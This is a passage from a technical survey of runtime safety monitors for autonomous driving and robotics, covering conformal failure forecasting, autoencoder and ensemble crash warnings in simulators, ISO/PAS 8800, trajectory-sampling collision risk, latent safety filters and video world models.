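These failures partly reflect what Feng and colleagues count as correct. They count an alarm for an ordinary street in another dataset as an error, but the other detectors are designed to flag any image unlike their training data, including such a street. Feng and colleagues' definition is more useful for a car that moves to a new building. It still doesn't match danger exactly, because their list of hazardous movements includes a turn at a junction, which the training drives left out. A motion detector might also miss a stationary stepladder, since the ladder would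 produce much the same flow as any familiar object in that place.

The full detector takes 7.6 milliseconds on a workstation but about half a second on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer common in robot cars. Feng and colleagues therefore made a version that uses only two frames and 8-bit numbers, and ran it with a plug-in accelerator from Google. This version takes 58 milliseconds, fast enough for 17 images per second. But using only two frames makes the detector much less accurate. When they trained on real drives and tested on simulated hazards, the F1 score before the conversion to 8-bit numbers was 0.54 with two frames and 0.86 with seven.

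### Conformal monitors that forecast danger

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) forecast safety violations instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs. They support this choice with a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed gravity or the pole's length and mass, the cart's movements often became very improbable under the training data. A simple neural network still kept the pole upright in many of these cases, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs would have stopped the cart unnecessarily.

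The monitor takes a safety rule, such as "stay at least 0.3 metres from every obstacle for the next two seconds", and forecasts the smallest margin by which the car will meet it. If the forecast gaps are 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 metres, the smallest margin is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 metres. A negative margin means a violation. The monitor also calculates a range around the forecast that should contain the true margin with a chosen probability. If the range extends from −0.2 to 0.4 metres, a violation is possible even though the forecast margin is positive.

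Standard conformal prediction gives such ranges only for exchangeable data. Lin and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction, which corrects itself as the car drives:

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the target error rate, δ_t is the error rate the method currently uses to set the width of the range, and γ is the step size. The error e_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers δ_t by 0.045, which widens the range, and each success raises it by 0.005. One miss therefore balances nine successes, so the long-run error rate approaches 10 percent no matter how the surroundings change.

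The guarantee needs no assumption about the data, but it is loose over short periods. If δ_t starts at 0.1, the formula bounds the gap between the actual and target error rates by 0.95/(0.05 × T) after T forecasts. At 20 forecasts per second, that is 1.9 percentage points after 50 seconds but 19 points after 5 seconds. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so the misses could all occur in the seconds before a crash.

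Wide ranges lead to more false alarms, so the monitor also learns new forecasting models as conditions change. Lin and colleagues tested it on a small F1Tenth race car among fixed obstacles and on a race car among moving obstacles. They report that it detected most violations in time and lost less precision than adaptive conformal prediction alone.

However, Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor receives error-free information about the map, the car's state and all obstacles, which removes the problem that the VAE methods address. They also assume that the safety rule stays the same. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) addresses both issues with a monitor that works from camera images under changing rules. Safety filters that act on the latent states of a world model also use conformal thresholds.

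Dario and colleagues apply their common framework for runtime monitors to vision-based landing. They still cite the older detector of Cai and Koutsoukos, alongside conformal methods for object detection.

### What safety standards for road vehicles require

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it doesn't cover a remote-control car in a corridor. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

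The specification addresses dangerous behaviour caused by systematic errors, random hardware faults and what ISO calls "output insufficiencies". An output insufficiency can occur even when all the software and hardware work as designed. For example, a distance estimate can be 11 metres off in heavy rain because the network never trained on such images.

Manufacturers have to argue that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and the ISO specification describes properties of AI systems that can support this argument. According to ISO's summary, it focuses on machine learning but doesn't give details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It therefore leaves manufacturers to choose between a VAE, SVDD and other monitors.

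ISO's table of contents for an August 2024 draft lists sections on metrics and threshold design, on data, and on architectural measures. According to an earlier summary of the project, architectural measures are meant to control and mitigate failures (ISO's wording also covers testing and data quality). A monitor with a fallback controller fits that description. The trade publication All About Industries lists runtime safeguards, operational monitoring, requirements, datasets and test results among the evidence that manufacturers can use.

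A conformal p-value could help justify a threshold in such an argument, provided the calibration images represent the roads where the vehicle will drive. The manufacturer would need separate evidence about the hazards the monitor misses and the safety of the fallback. The risk assessment should also include unnecessary emergency stops.

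## How well the warnings predict crashes in driving simulators

A runtime monitor can prevent a crash only if its alarm comes early enough for the car to act. In a driving simulator, researchers can let a network drive until it fails, then check whether the monitor's score rose before the failure and how many seconds earlier. Ordinary driving recordings rarely allow this test because they contain few or no crashes.

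### Staging failures and scoring alarms

In these tests, the network drives in a closed loop, so each steering command changes the car's position and therefore the next camera image. Researchers train the network until it can complete several laps in good weather without an accident. They then change the weather or the light until the car hits something or leaves the road.

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) count a failure only when the car as a whole breaks a requirement, such as staying on the road. This avoids having to decide which individual steering predictions are wrong. They point out that nobody knows the ideal steering angle for a new scene, or how far a prediction may deviate from it before it counts as an error. A car can also recover from one poor steering command.

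The scoring method divides each recorded drive into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counts as correct if it falls in the window that ends 50 frames (more than four seconds) before a failure. An alarm in a window with no failure ahead counts as false. The method excludes the 60 frames after each failure, when the car is getting back on track.

These rules affect the results considerably. A warning counts as a miss if it is the monitor's only one and comes one second before the crash. An alarm in thick fog counts as false if the car stays on the road, even though a passenger might have wanted it.

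### SelfOracle and its threshold

Stocco and colleagues built SelfOracle, a monitor that measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image. They tested it in Udacity's driving simulator on three tracks with three steering networks. The autoencoders and steering networks learned from sunny drives on the same tracks. For the test drives, they added rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, alone or in combination, and each condition grew stronger and weaker over 60 seconds. The car drove at up to 30 miles per hour (13 metres per second).

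SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a curve to the reconstruction errors from normal driving. If the error of each pixel follows a bell curve, the average squared error roughly follows a gamma distribution, which is never negative and has a long tail towards high values:

f(e) = β^α e^(α−1) exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

Here e is the reconstruction error, α sets the shape of the curve, β sets its scale, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In one example the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, so the average error is α/β, or 0.038. The threshold for a false alarm rate of 5 percent is 0.056, because the fitted curve puts 5 percent of errors above that value. For a rate of 1 percent, the threshold is 0.065.

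Engineers could read both thresholds directly off the recorded errors as percentiles. The curve is more useful for very low false alarm rates such as 1 in 10,000, because even a long recording contains few examples, but the threshold then depends on the curve's tail being accurate. The reasoning behind the curve is only approximate. Averaging over n independent pixels with equal spread would give α = n/2. An α of 15 therefore corresponds to just 30 independent pixels, so the errors of neighbouring pixels evidently rise and fall together.

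While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the last few reconstruction errors and compares the average with the threshold, so that a single odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

### What SelfOracle detected

Stocco and colleagues compared several autoencoders with DeepRoad, an earlier method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. They wrote their own version of DeepRoad because its code wasn't available. The table gives totals over the three steering networks.

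| Detector | Intended false alarm rate | Failures announced | False alarms in altered conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5% | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| VAE | 1% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 59.7% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| DeepRoad | 5% | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% |
| DeepRoad | 1% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 4.0% |

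The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1 percent alongside the detection rate of 77 percent, but the detailed results show a false alarm rate of 4.6 percent at that setting. With windows of three seconds, this is about one false alarm per minute of normal driving. The stricter threshold reduces this to roughly one every 25 minutes, but the VAE then misses 44 percent of the failures. The VAE was also hardly better than the simple autoencoder, which has a single hidden layer.

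At the looser threshold, 28 percent of the VAE's alarms in altered conditions preceded a failure. Alarms were still far more common before failures than at other times on the same drives, so they carried some information about danger. But in the robot-car experiments of McAllister and colleagues, an alarm based on a VAE's NLL averted fewer crashes than random stopping. Much of the difference is probably due to what caused the failures. In the simulator, bad weather makes the image look unfamiliar and the network steer badly, whereas a robot car under random steering often crashes into a familiar-looking wall.

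SelfOracle's warnings were nearly as accurate six seconds before a failure as they were closer to it. At full speed the car covers about 80 metres in that time. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result, because the injected weather builds up gradually and changes the images long before the car leaves the road. The test therefore gives little information about sudden hazards, such as a pedestrian who steps into the lane.

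### Ensembles and dropout on the same failures

A reconstruction error doesn't depend on the steering network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested whether uncertainty about the steering angle gives better warnings. It measured uncertainty as the variance of the angles from an ensemble or from repeated runs with dropout, and set thresholds with the same gamma curve.

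Grewal and colleagues studied 265 failures from three groups of simulated drives. The first group has extreme weather and darkness, the second has milder rain, fog and snow, and the third has sunny weather but a faulty steering network, into which researchers deliberately introduced mistakes such as inadequate training. Grewal and colleagues looked for warnings one, two and three seconds before each failure, citing earlier work that found three seconds enough to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour. They also ran SelfOracle and ThirdEye on the same failures. ThirdEye maps the pixels that the steering network relies on and raises an alarm when the map changes unusually.

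The table averages the results over the three groups. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over the three warning times.

| Monitor | Announced 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before | Precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
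| SelfOracle (VAE) | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% | over 200 ms |

The ensemble of five predicted more failures than SelfOracle, raised fewer false alarms and took a fifth of the time. Its networks ran in parallel on a desktop processor with 16 virtual cores, so a small robot's computer would probably take longer. Dropout predicted almost as many failures as the ensembles, but nearly two thirds of its alarms were false, and more runs didn't help.

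These percentages aren't comparable with those from the original SelfOracle test, where an alarm had to come more than four seconds ahead. The results also differed widely between the groups, which the averages don't show. In extreme weather, SelfOracle had a precision of 72 percent and caught 95 percent of failures, while the ensemble of five had a precision of only 42 percent but caught every failure. Grewal and colleagues combine the two measures in an F3 score, which gives much more weight to missed failures than to false alarms. Even on that score, SelfOracle did better than the ensemble of five in extreme weather, with 92 against 87. Only the ensemble of 50 was better than SelfOracle in every group.

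SelfOracle was weakest with the faulty networks. It predicted 82 percent of their failures one second ahead but only 41 percent three seconds ahead, while the ensemble of five predicted 81 percent at three seconds. The sunny images resemble the autoencoder's training images, so it detects nothing unusual until the car drifts into an unfamiliar position, which may happen only just before the car leaves the road.

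Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their ensembles, kept only those that drove well, and apparently ran them on existing recordings of other networks driving. If so, the disagreement between the ensemble's networks can't have come directly from the faults. It more likely rose because the faulty network had steered the car into a position where the right steering angle is hard to predict. The result supports using an ensemble to monitor another driver, but is weaker evidence that a network's own uncertainty would reveal its defects.

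The comparison also uses each monitor's best threshold, chosen from several candidates by its results on these same failures. An engineer can't choose a threshold this way for future weather, because the failures haven't happened yet. The choice matters less for the ensembles, which did well at every threshold, than for dropout, which got worse at the strictest ones.

### A planner that acts on disagreement

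In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used disagreement among the models in an ensemble to choose a safer path, not only to raise an alarm. The team, which included McAllister and Levine from the robot car work, notes that the earlier method succeeded in simple visual tasks but has no guarantees.

The new planner, robust imitative planning, has no collision predictor. It uses an ensemble of density models, each of which estimates how likely an expert driver would be to take a path y in a scene x. The models learn from recordings of expert driving, in this case by the simulator's autopilot. If q_k is the k-th model, the disagreement about a path is

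u(y) = Var_k[log q_k(y | x)]

Suppose three models give one path log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −9, and another path −4 each. A planner that averages the scores picks the first path, with −3.7 against −4. But the −9 means that, under one model, an expert would be very unlikely to drive that path, perhaps because it leads off the road. A worst-case planner uses the lowest of each path's three scores, so it picks the second. Filos and colleagues tested both rules, and also a best-case rule that uses the highest score.

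The models were trained in one simulated town and then tested on CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. The table shows the percentage of drives that reached the destination without an accident or traffic violation.

| Planner | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single density model | 74 | 47 | 70 | 20 |
| Ensemble, best case | 69 | 51 | 75 | 6 |
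| Ensemble, average | 84 | 65 | 98 | 38 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87 | 63 | 88 | 42 |

The most informative comparison is between the best-case and worst-case rules, because both use an ensemble and differ only in how they combine its scores. In roundabouts, switching from the best-case to the worst-case rule raised the success rate from 6 to 42 percent. On abnormal turns, the standard errors are 9 to 14 percentage points, so some of the differences there could be due to chance.

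Even the best version failed on more than half of its roundabout drives, a setting absent from its training. Choosing cautiously between paths helps only if the models can identify a good one. Filos and colleagues show examples in which the planner's uncertainty rises and the car still fails to recover. In their adaptive version, an expert takes over when the uncertainty u(y) exceeds a threshold, and the system then learns from what the expert does. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but Filos and colleagues acknowledge that it needs many demonstrations and can lose earlier skills.

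The researchers tested the warnings by collecting 50 crashes for each method and recording the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They found the ensemble's variance useful for predicting crashes, but not the single model's negative log-likelihood. The text gives no false alarm rate, so it doesn't show how often a car relying on the variance would stop unnecessarily.

The planner searches for a path by repeatedly adjusting a candidate path to raise its score. Choosing from 64 stored paths instead was about 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it wasn't useful in unfamiliar ones, where the car may need a path it has never driven.

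### Judging a monitor by novelty or by error

SelfOracle's false alarms in harmless fog raise the question of what a monitor should detect. Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should be judged by the errors they catch, and warn that a monitor that detects novelty well can give a false sense of safety. They demonstrated this by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which was possible because they knew which images came from outside the training distribution. They tested two classification networks on three collections of small images, each combined with nine kinds of change, including new types of object, blur, altered brightness and adversarial attacks.

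Even for new types of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the networks' errors in most cases, because networks also misclassify some familiar images. It missed a larger share when the images had changed in quality or an attacker had altered them. It also rejected many correct predictions. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the images, one network's accuracy fell from 94 to 80 percent, so a detector that flagged every brightened image would have rejected a correct prediction four times out of five. The ranking of six real monitors also changed depending on whether the researchers scored them on detecting novelty or errors.

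A common argument is that engineers can't label errors in conditions they don't foresee. Stocco and colleagues argue that if engineers had data from unexpected driving conditions beforehand, they would use it to train a better network. A monitor therefore has to learn what is normal and flag departures from it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about testing a monitor and the other is about building it. Guérin and colleagues also fit their monitors without examples of unsafe inputs. They ask only that researchers count errors afterwards, when the correct answers are known, as the simulator studies do by counting crashes. But the simulator tests include only conditions that researchers thought of, such as rain, snow and fog.

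In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas, Guérin and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats. They set each monitor's threshold with and without examples of the threat it would later face. Thresholds set with those examples worked best, and the team concluded that engineers can't expect comparable results without them. Adding examples of other threats didn't solve the problem. For an unknown threat, they recommend using only familiar data and choosing the threshold that best balances errors caught against correct predictions accepted. Their result suggests that simulator studies with thresholds chosen on the test failures, like that of Grewal and colleagues, overestimate how well the monitors would work in unforeseen conditions.

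Dario and colleagues treat novelty monitors and error monitors as complementary. They also add a monitor for the operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers intend the system to work. A car that isn't meant to drive in snow should hand over control when snow falls, whether or not its network is about to make a mistake. So an alarm that counts as false in a crash test may be correct by this standard.

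*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), a study of aircraft, proposes rejecting a prediction if the network hasn't activated the internal features that such a prediction normally relies on. This could catch a bad prediction even when the network is confident and the image looks ordinary. The study calls the rejected inputs "out of model scope", a term Guérin and colleagues use differently, for inputs that lead to errors.

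Access to a driving network's internal features may help predict failures less than expected. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained monitors to predict when a network's planned path would have a large average error. A monitor that used only the car's state, the driving command and the planned path reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.868 for one that used the network's internal features. Both learned from labelled failures, which engineers can collect only in conditions they have already recorded.

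### From alarm to braking

In the tests of SelfOracle and the steering ensembles, the monitors scored recorded drives, so their alarms never slowed the car. A warning three seconds ahead might come too late if the fallback is slow, or might not prevent a crash if the fallback handles fog as badly as the network does. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which warnings trigger the brakes while the simulated car is driving. Its monitors learn from a planner's outputs which plans are likely to cause a collision.

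In some recent simulator tests, uncertainty gave no usable warning. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several safety systems in two dangerous encounters. When animals crossed the road, a monitor based on the planner's uncertainty never raised an alarm. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, the monitor's score rose, but not for the three consecutive updates needed to trigger an intervention, and the car hit the pedestrian. A system that directly checked the planned path stopped for the animals and avoided the pedestrian.

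These two encounters illustrate the strengths of the paper's proposed system, so they can't be used to estimate how often uncertainty monitors fail. But the pedestrian case shows the drawback of waiting for a warning to persist, and SelfOracle's averaging has a similar drawback.

Stocco and colleagues, Grewal and colleagues, and Filos and colleagues report no tests of their monitors on a physical car and no use by a vehicle manufacturer. Grewal and colleagues list trials on physical test vehicles as future work. Filos and colleagues tested their planner on real recordings from Boston and Singapore, but it never controlled a car there. In Boston, its planned paths deviated from the recorded ones by an average of 3.3 metres, compared with 3.6 metres for a single model.

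## Estimating collision risk by sampling possible futures

The method of McAllister and colleagues samples guesses at the scene in front of the camera. Even a correct guess doesn't determine what happens next. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step into the road, and the same image can precede either. Newer methods therefore use generative models to sample possible futures.

If F is one possible future, the collision probability of a steering plan A is

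p(collision | x, A) = ∫ c(F, A) p(F | x, A) dF

Here x is what the car has observed, and c(F, A) is 1 if plan A leads to a collision in future F and 0 otherwise. The generative model supplies p(F | x, A), and the car approximates the integral by drawing samples from it. Depending on the method, a sample is a set of paths on a map, a sequence of latent variables or a short video.

### Sampling paths for other road users

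A trajectory forecaster takes the recent positions of nearby road users, often with a map, and outputs samples of their future paths. It doesn't need recordings of crashes, because the car can check geometrically whether a sampled path comes too close to its own.

Many forecasters are conditional VAEs. Janjoš, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Unscented Autoencoders for Trajectory Prediction*, describe these as among the most widely used models for the task in automated driving. An ordinary VAE encodes an image and rebuilds it. A conditional VAE encodes a future path, given the past, and rebuilds the path. It has three networks:

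1. The encoder q(z | x, F) receives both the past and the recorded future and outputs a distribution over z.
2. The conditional prior p(z | x) receives only the past.
3. The decoder p(F | x, z) turns the past and a value of z into a future path.

Training maximises

E[log p(F | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, F) ‖ p(z | x))

This is the VAE objective with a prior that depends on the situation. The second term pulls the prior towards the encodings of futures that followed similar situations. On the road, the car can't observe the future, so it skips the encoder, draws z from the conditional prior and decodes it. *RAP* (2022), a paper on risk-aware prediction, uses the conditional VAE because its latent variables have a useful structure.

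In *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025), z has only 25 possible values, which stand for different kinds of behaviour. The forecast adds them up:

p(F | x) = Σ p(F | x, z) p(z | x)

For example, a driver who meets a pedestrian may yield or speed up to pass first. Suppose that after two seconds a driver who yields has stopped, and one who speeds up is 20 metres further on. If both are equally common, a network that outputs the single path with the smallest squared error will predict a position 10 metres past the stopping point, where neither driver would be. With separate values of z, about half of the sampled paths stop and half pass.

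The sampled paths of different road users also have to be consistent with each other. The traffic model in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) gives each road user its own distribution over z, then decodes all their paths jointly with a network that passes information between road users. Its training penalises sampled futures in which vehicles hit each other or leave the drivable area. This makes the simulated traffic more realistic, but a planner that counted collisions in these samples would probably underestimate the risk.

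### Counting collisions

To estimate a plan's collision probability, the car draws N futures and counts the number k in which another road user comes too close. The estimate is k/N, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the estimated probability. If 15 of 500 samples collide, the estimate is 3 percent and the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, or a quarter of the estimate.

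Estimating the probability of a rare collision takes many more samples. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the same relative accuracy requires about 160,000 samples. With only 500, there is a 95 percent chance that no sample contains a collision, which would make the estimate zero.

When the car chooses the plan with the lowest estimated risk, that estimate is biased downward. Suppose 100 plans all have a true risk of 3 percent, and the car draws 500 independent samples for each. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 1.3 percent, so the chosen plan's true risk is more than twice its estimated risk.

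Drawing more samples reduces sampling error but doesn't correct errors in the forecasting model. If the model generates reckless drivers a third as often as they really occur, a million samples will produce a precise estimate of collision risk that is far too low.

Janjoš and colleagues replace random draws of z with unscented sampling, which picks fixed points from the distribution. This avoids unlucky draws that miss part of the distribution. Their full model improved on earlier forecasters on a dataset of interactive driving. However, a small set of fixed points can't estimate a probability as low as 1 in 10,000.

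Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, calculate the risk with a formula instead. Their forecast adds three things to a central path: a choice between manoeuvres, a drift that stays between −a and a, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Within one manoeuvre, an error of r in one direction has the density

[Φ((r + a)/σ) − Φ((r − a)/σ)] / (2a)

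where Φ is the bell-curve function that Xu and colleagues use for their collision probability. The formula gives even a rare collision a probability without any sampling, but that probability depends on the assumed shape being right for large errors.

Zhang and Alanwar tested their forecasts on 39,829 cases from nuScenes with a static obstacle and a six-second horizon. When they counted each trajectory once, their forecasts had 30 percent fewer collisions at a false alarm rate of about 10 percent than a mixture of two Gaussians with the same encoder. The mixture did better when they counted individual time steps.

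Researchers often compare forecasters by sampling 20 paths from each and measuring the error of the most accurate one. By this measure, a conditional VAE beat the basic version of Zhang and Alanwar's model on pedestrian recordings, with an average error of 0.240 metres against 0.265. However, a model can score well by including one good path, even if it doesn't sample each behaviour as often as it occurs. If a manoeuvre happens 3 percent of the time but makes up 30 percent of a model's samples, the model can still score well, although its estimated collision probability could be ten times too high.

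### Sampling a reaction to each plan

A forecast that ignores the car's plan leaves out how other drivers would react to it. In dense traffic, every gap may then appear closed and the car may wait indefinitely, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction* (Ivanovic, Leung et al., 2020) therefore gives its conditional VAE the robot's candidate actions as an additional input.

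Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, do the same with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Their planner repeats these steps:

1. It draws M random variations of its current plan and calculates the car's path under each.
2. For each path, the transformer generates B possible futures for the surrounding vehicles. It moves all of them forward one time step at a time, and each step depends on the earlier positions of every vehicle, including the car's planned positions.
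3. The planner gives each plan a cost S, which includes the estimated collision risk.
4. It averages the plans, with weights proportional to exp(−(S − ρ)/β). Here ρ is the lowest cost, and β sets how strongly the planner favours cheap plans. A plan that costs 2β more than the cheapest gets 14 percent of its weight.
5. The car carries out the first command and starts again.

The planner can therefore choose to edge forward in a merge, because the other drivers' reactions show who will yield. In closed-loop simulations, the planner drove more safely and efficiently than planners that forecast first and then plan.

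Mustafa and colleagues warn that earlier planners that account for other drivers' reactions can become aggressive, because they predict that others will make way. Their own planner samples several reactions to each plan, so a sample in which a driver refuses to yield can raise the estimated risk. This works only if such drivers are common enough in the training data to appear among the samples.

To save time, the transformer chooses only among the K most likely movements at each step. A sudden swerve with a 1 percent chance that isn't among the K will never appear, however many futures the planner draws. Mustafa and colleagues replace each sampled position with a bell curve, which gives some probability to nearby positions, but a swerve into the next lane may be too far from any sample for this to help.

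### Safety filters that work on latent states

Some world models predict how a scene will develop without producing images. An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state z, and a second network predicts the next z from the current one and the robot's action. These models are trained much like a VAE, except that the prior for each z is the prediction from the previous step.

A latent safety filter uses these predictions to override dangerous actions. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes such filters as a way to handle requirements that are hard to express in equations, such as not spilling the contents of a container. Engineers who have good equations don't need a learned world model. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a car's motion with eight numbers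 and gives the filter the track boundaries and the friction. The filter kept a full-size car driving close to the limit of tyre grip within the track boundaries in every test session. A robot that has only camera images must learn both the obstacles and the motion from data.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, start with a classifier ℓ(z), which is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures such as collisions. From it they learn a value function:

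V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. V(z) is the lowest safety margin that the robot will reach if it takes the best possible actions from now on.

Suppose a car that can't brake is heading for a wall, and the margin ℓ is currently 0.8. If the car turns as sharply as possible now, ℓ falls to 0.1 and then recovers, so V is 0.1. If it waits half a second before turning, ℓ may fall to −0.2. In that case, V is already negative when the turn begins, although the car hasn't touched the wall.

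The filter can run alongside any controller. If the controller's next action leads to a state where V exceeds a small margin δ, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the safest action it has learned. A collision predictor rates one plan, whereas V indicates whether any course of action can still prevent a failure.

The filter learns V by trial and error inside the world model, so it learns the model's mistakes too. Seo and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a certain dangerous region. When they simulated a path into that region, the world model's next image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions rates driving into the region as safe.

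### Treating disagreement as an obstacle

To find predictions that the robot can't trust, Seo and colleagues train an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state. Each outputs a bell curve. The uncertainty u is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. For two networks whose bell curves have the same standard deviation σ and whose means differ by d in one dimension, their version of entropy gives

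u = −log[(1 + exp(−d²/(4σ²)))/2]

If d is 4, u is 0.67 when σ is 1 but only 0.12 when σ is 4. The same difference gives a smaller u when both networks predict a noisy outcome, so u mainly measures weight uncertainty.

A predicted step with u above a threshold ε counts as a failure, just like a collision. The filter replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. V then also becomes negative where the robot can no longer avoid unreliable predictions, and the filter steers away before it gets there. A runtime monitor would only raise an alarm on arrival.

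Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on recordings not used in training. They calibrate on whole recordings because the steps within a recording depend on each other. For each recording, they find the 95th percentile of u across its steps. With 100 recordings, ε is the 96th smallest of these values. For a new recording from the same source, there is at least a 95 percent chance that at least 95 percent of its steps stay within ε. Using the highest u in each recording would give a stricter guarantee, but noise would push ε so high that many unfamiliar steps would pass.

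In a test with the simulated car, the calibrated filter wrongly accepted 5 percent of unsafe states. Raising ε by 0.3 increased that share to 56 percent. Lowering ε by 0.3 reduced the share to 3 percent, but the filter then recognised only 85 percent of safe states instead of 93 percent.

As with other conformal monitors, this guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar recordings. It also depends on new drives resembling those recordings, which becomes less certain once the filter starts overriding actions.

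### Results with a simulated car and a robot arm

Seo and colleagues compared their filter, which accounts for uncertainty, with one that uses only the value function for known failures. In one test, the simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle after training on 1,000 expert drives and 50 random ones. The filter without uncertainty wrongly accepted 30 percent of unsafe states, while the filter with uncertainty accepted 5 percent. From 181 difficult starting positions, the car stayed safe in 63 percent of runs without uncertainty and 82 percent with it. Over all starting positions, the two filters were practically equal, at 98 and 97 percent.

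The advantage disappeared when the training data included 500 random drives, which contained more crashes. Both filters then classified states with a balanced accuracy of 97 percent. Accounting for uncertainty therefore helped most when crashes were scarce in the data. Seo and colleagues also helped the car in these tests by using its true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the test area.

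In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack without toppling it. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

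The filter in the last row measures uncertainty by the variance of the ensemble's mean predictions, without separating out the noise. It had slightly fewer failures than the filter based on u, but it left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82 percent of replays with the simpler filter and in 8 percent with the uncertainty-aware one. The difference is large, but it comes from a fixed tower and a stationary robot, and they didn't test the filter on a real car.

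### Video models that rarely generate a crash

Video world models generate the next few seconds of video from the current camera image and a planned path. A planner can generate a video for each candidate path and reject those that end in a crash. This requires a model that can generate crashes, but *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) finds that existing models rarely do.

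The cause is their training data. Common driving datasets contain almost no collisions, because drivers resolve most dangerous situations in time. A model trained on them learns what follows a dangerous situation only from the cases that ended well. The paper calls this survivorship bias. Kahn and colleagues avoided the problem by crashing small cars on purpose, which isn't an option with a full-size car.

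The team trained a new model on 7,700 clips of ordinary driving and 7,939 clips from a collection of dashcam accident videos, 6,194 of which show crashes. A VAE compresses the video frames. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps, then generates future frames in compressed form. Training gives extra weight to errors near other road users, much as Kulkarni and colleagues gave extra weight to errors on thin obstacles when training their VAE.

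The team then took 100 other accident videos and started the forecast up to two seconds before the collision. Each model received one image and the path the car actually took, and generated one video. People who didn't know which model had made a video judged whether it showed a collision. When the forecast started half a second before the accident, the new model generated a collision in 86 percent of the videos. Two earlier models, Vista and GEM, did so in 9 and 12 percent.

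In most of the collision-free videos from Vista and GEM, either the car left its prescribed path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In other videos, the other road user swerved away or vanished. Leaving the prescribed path is especially harmful for planning, because the video then shows the outcome of a different plan from the one being evaluated.

The new model also generated a collision in four of 50 collision-free dashcam clips (8 percent), compared with one for each of the earlier models. Because the sample is small, the new model's true rate on such clips could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 percent. On 100 clips of ordinary driving from nuScenes, no model generated a collision in more than one clip.

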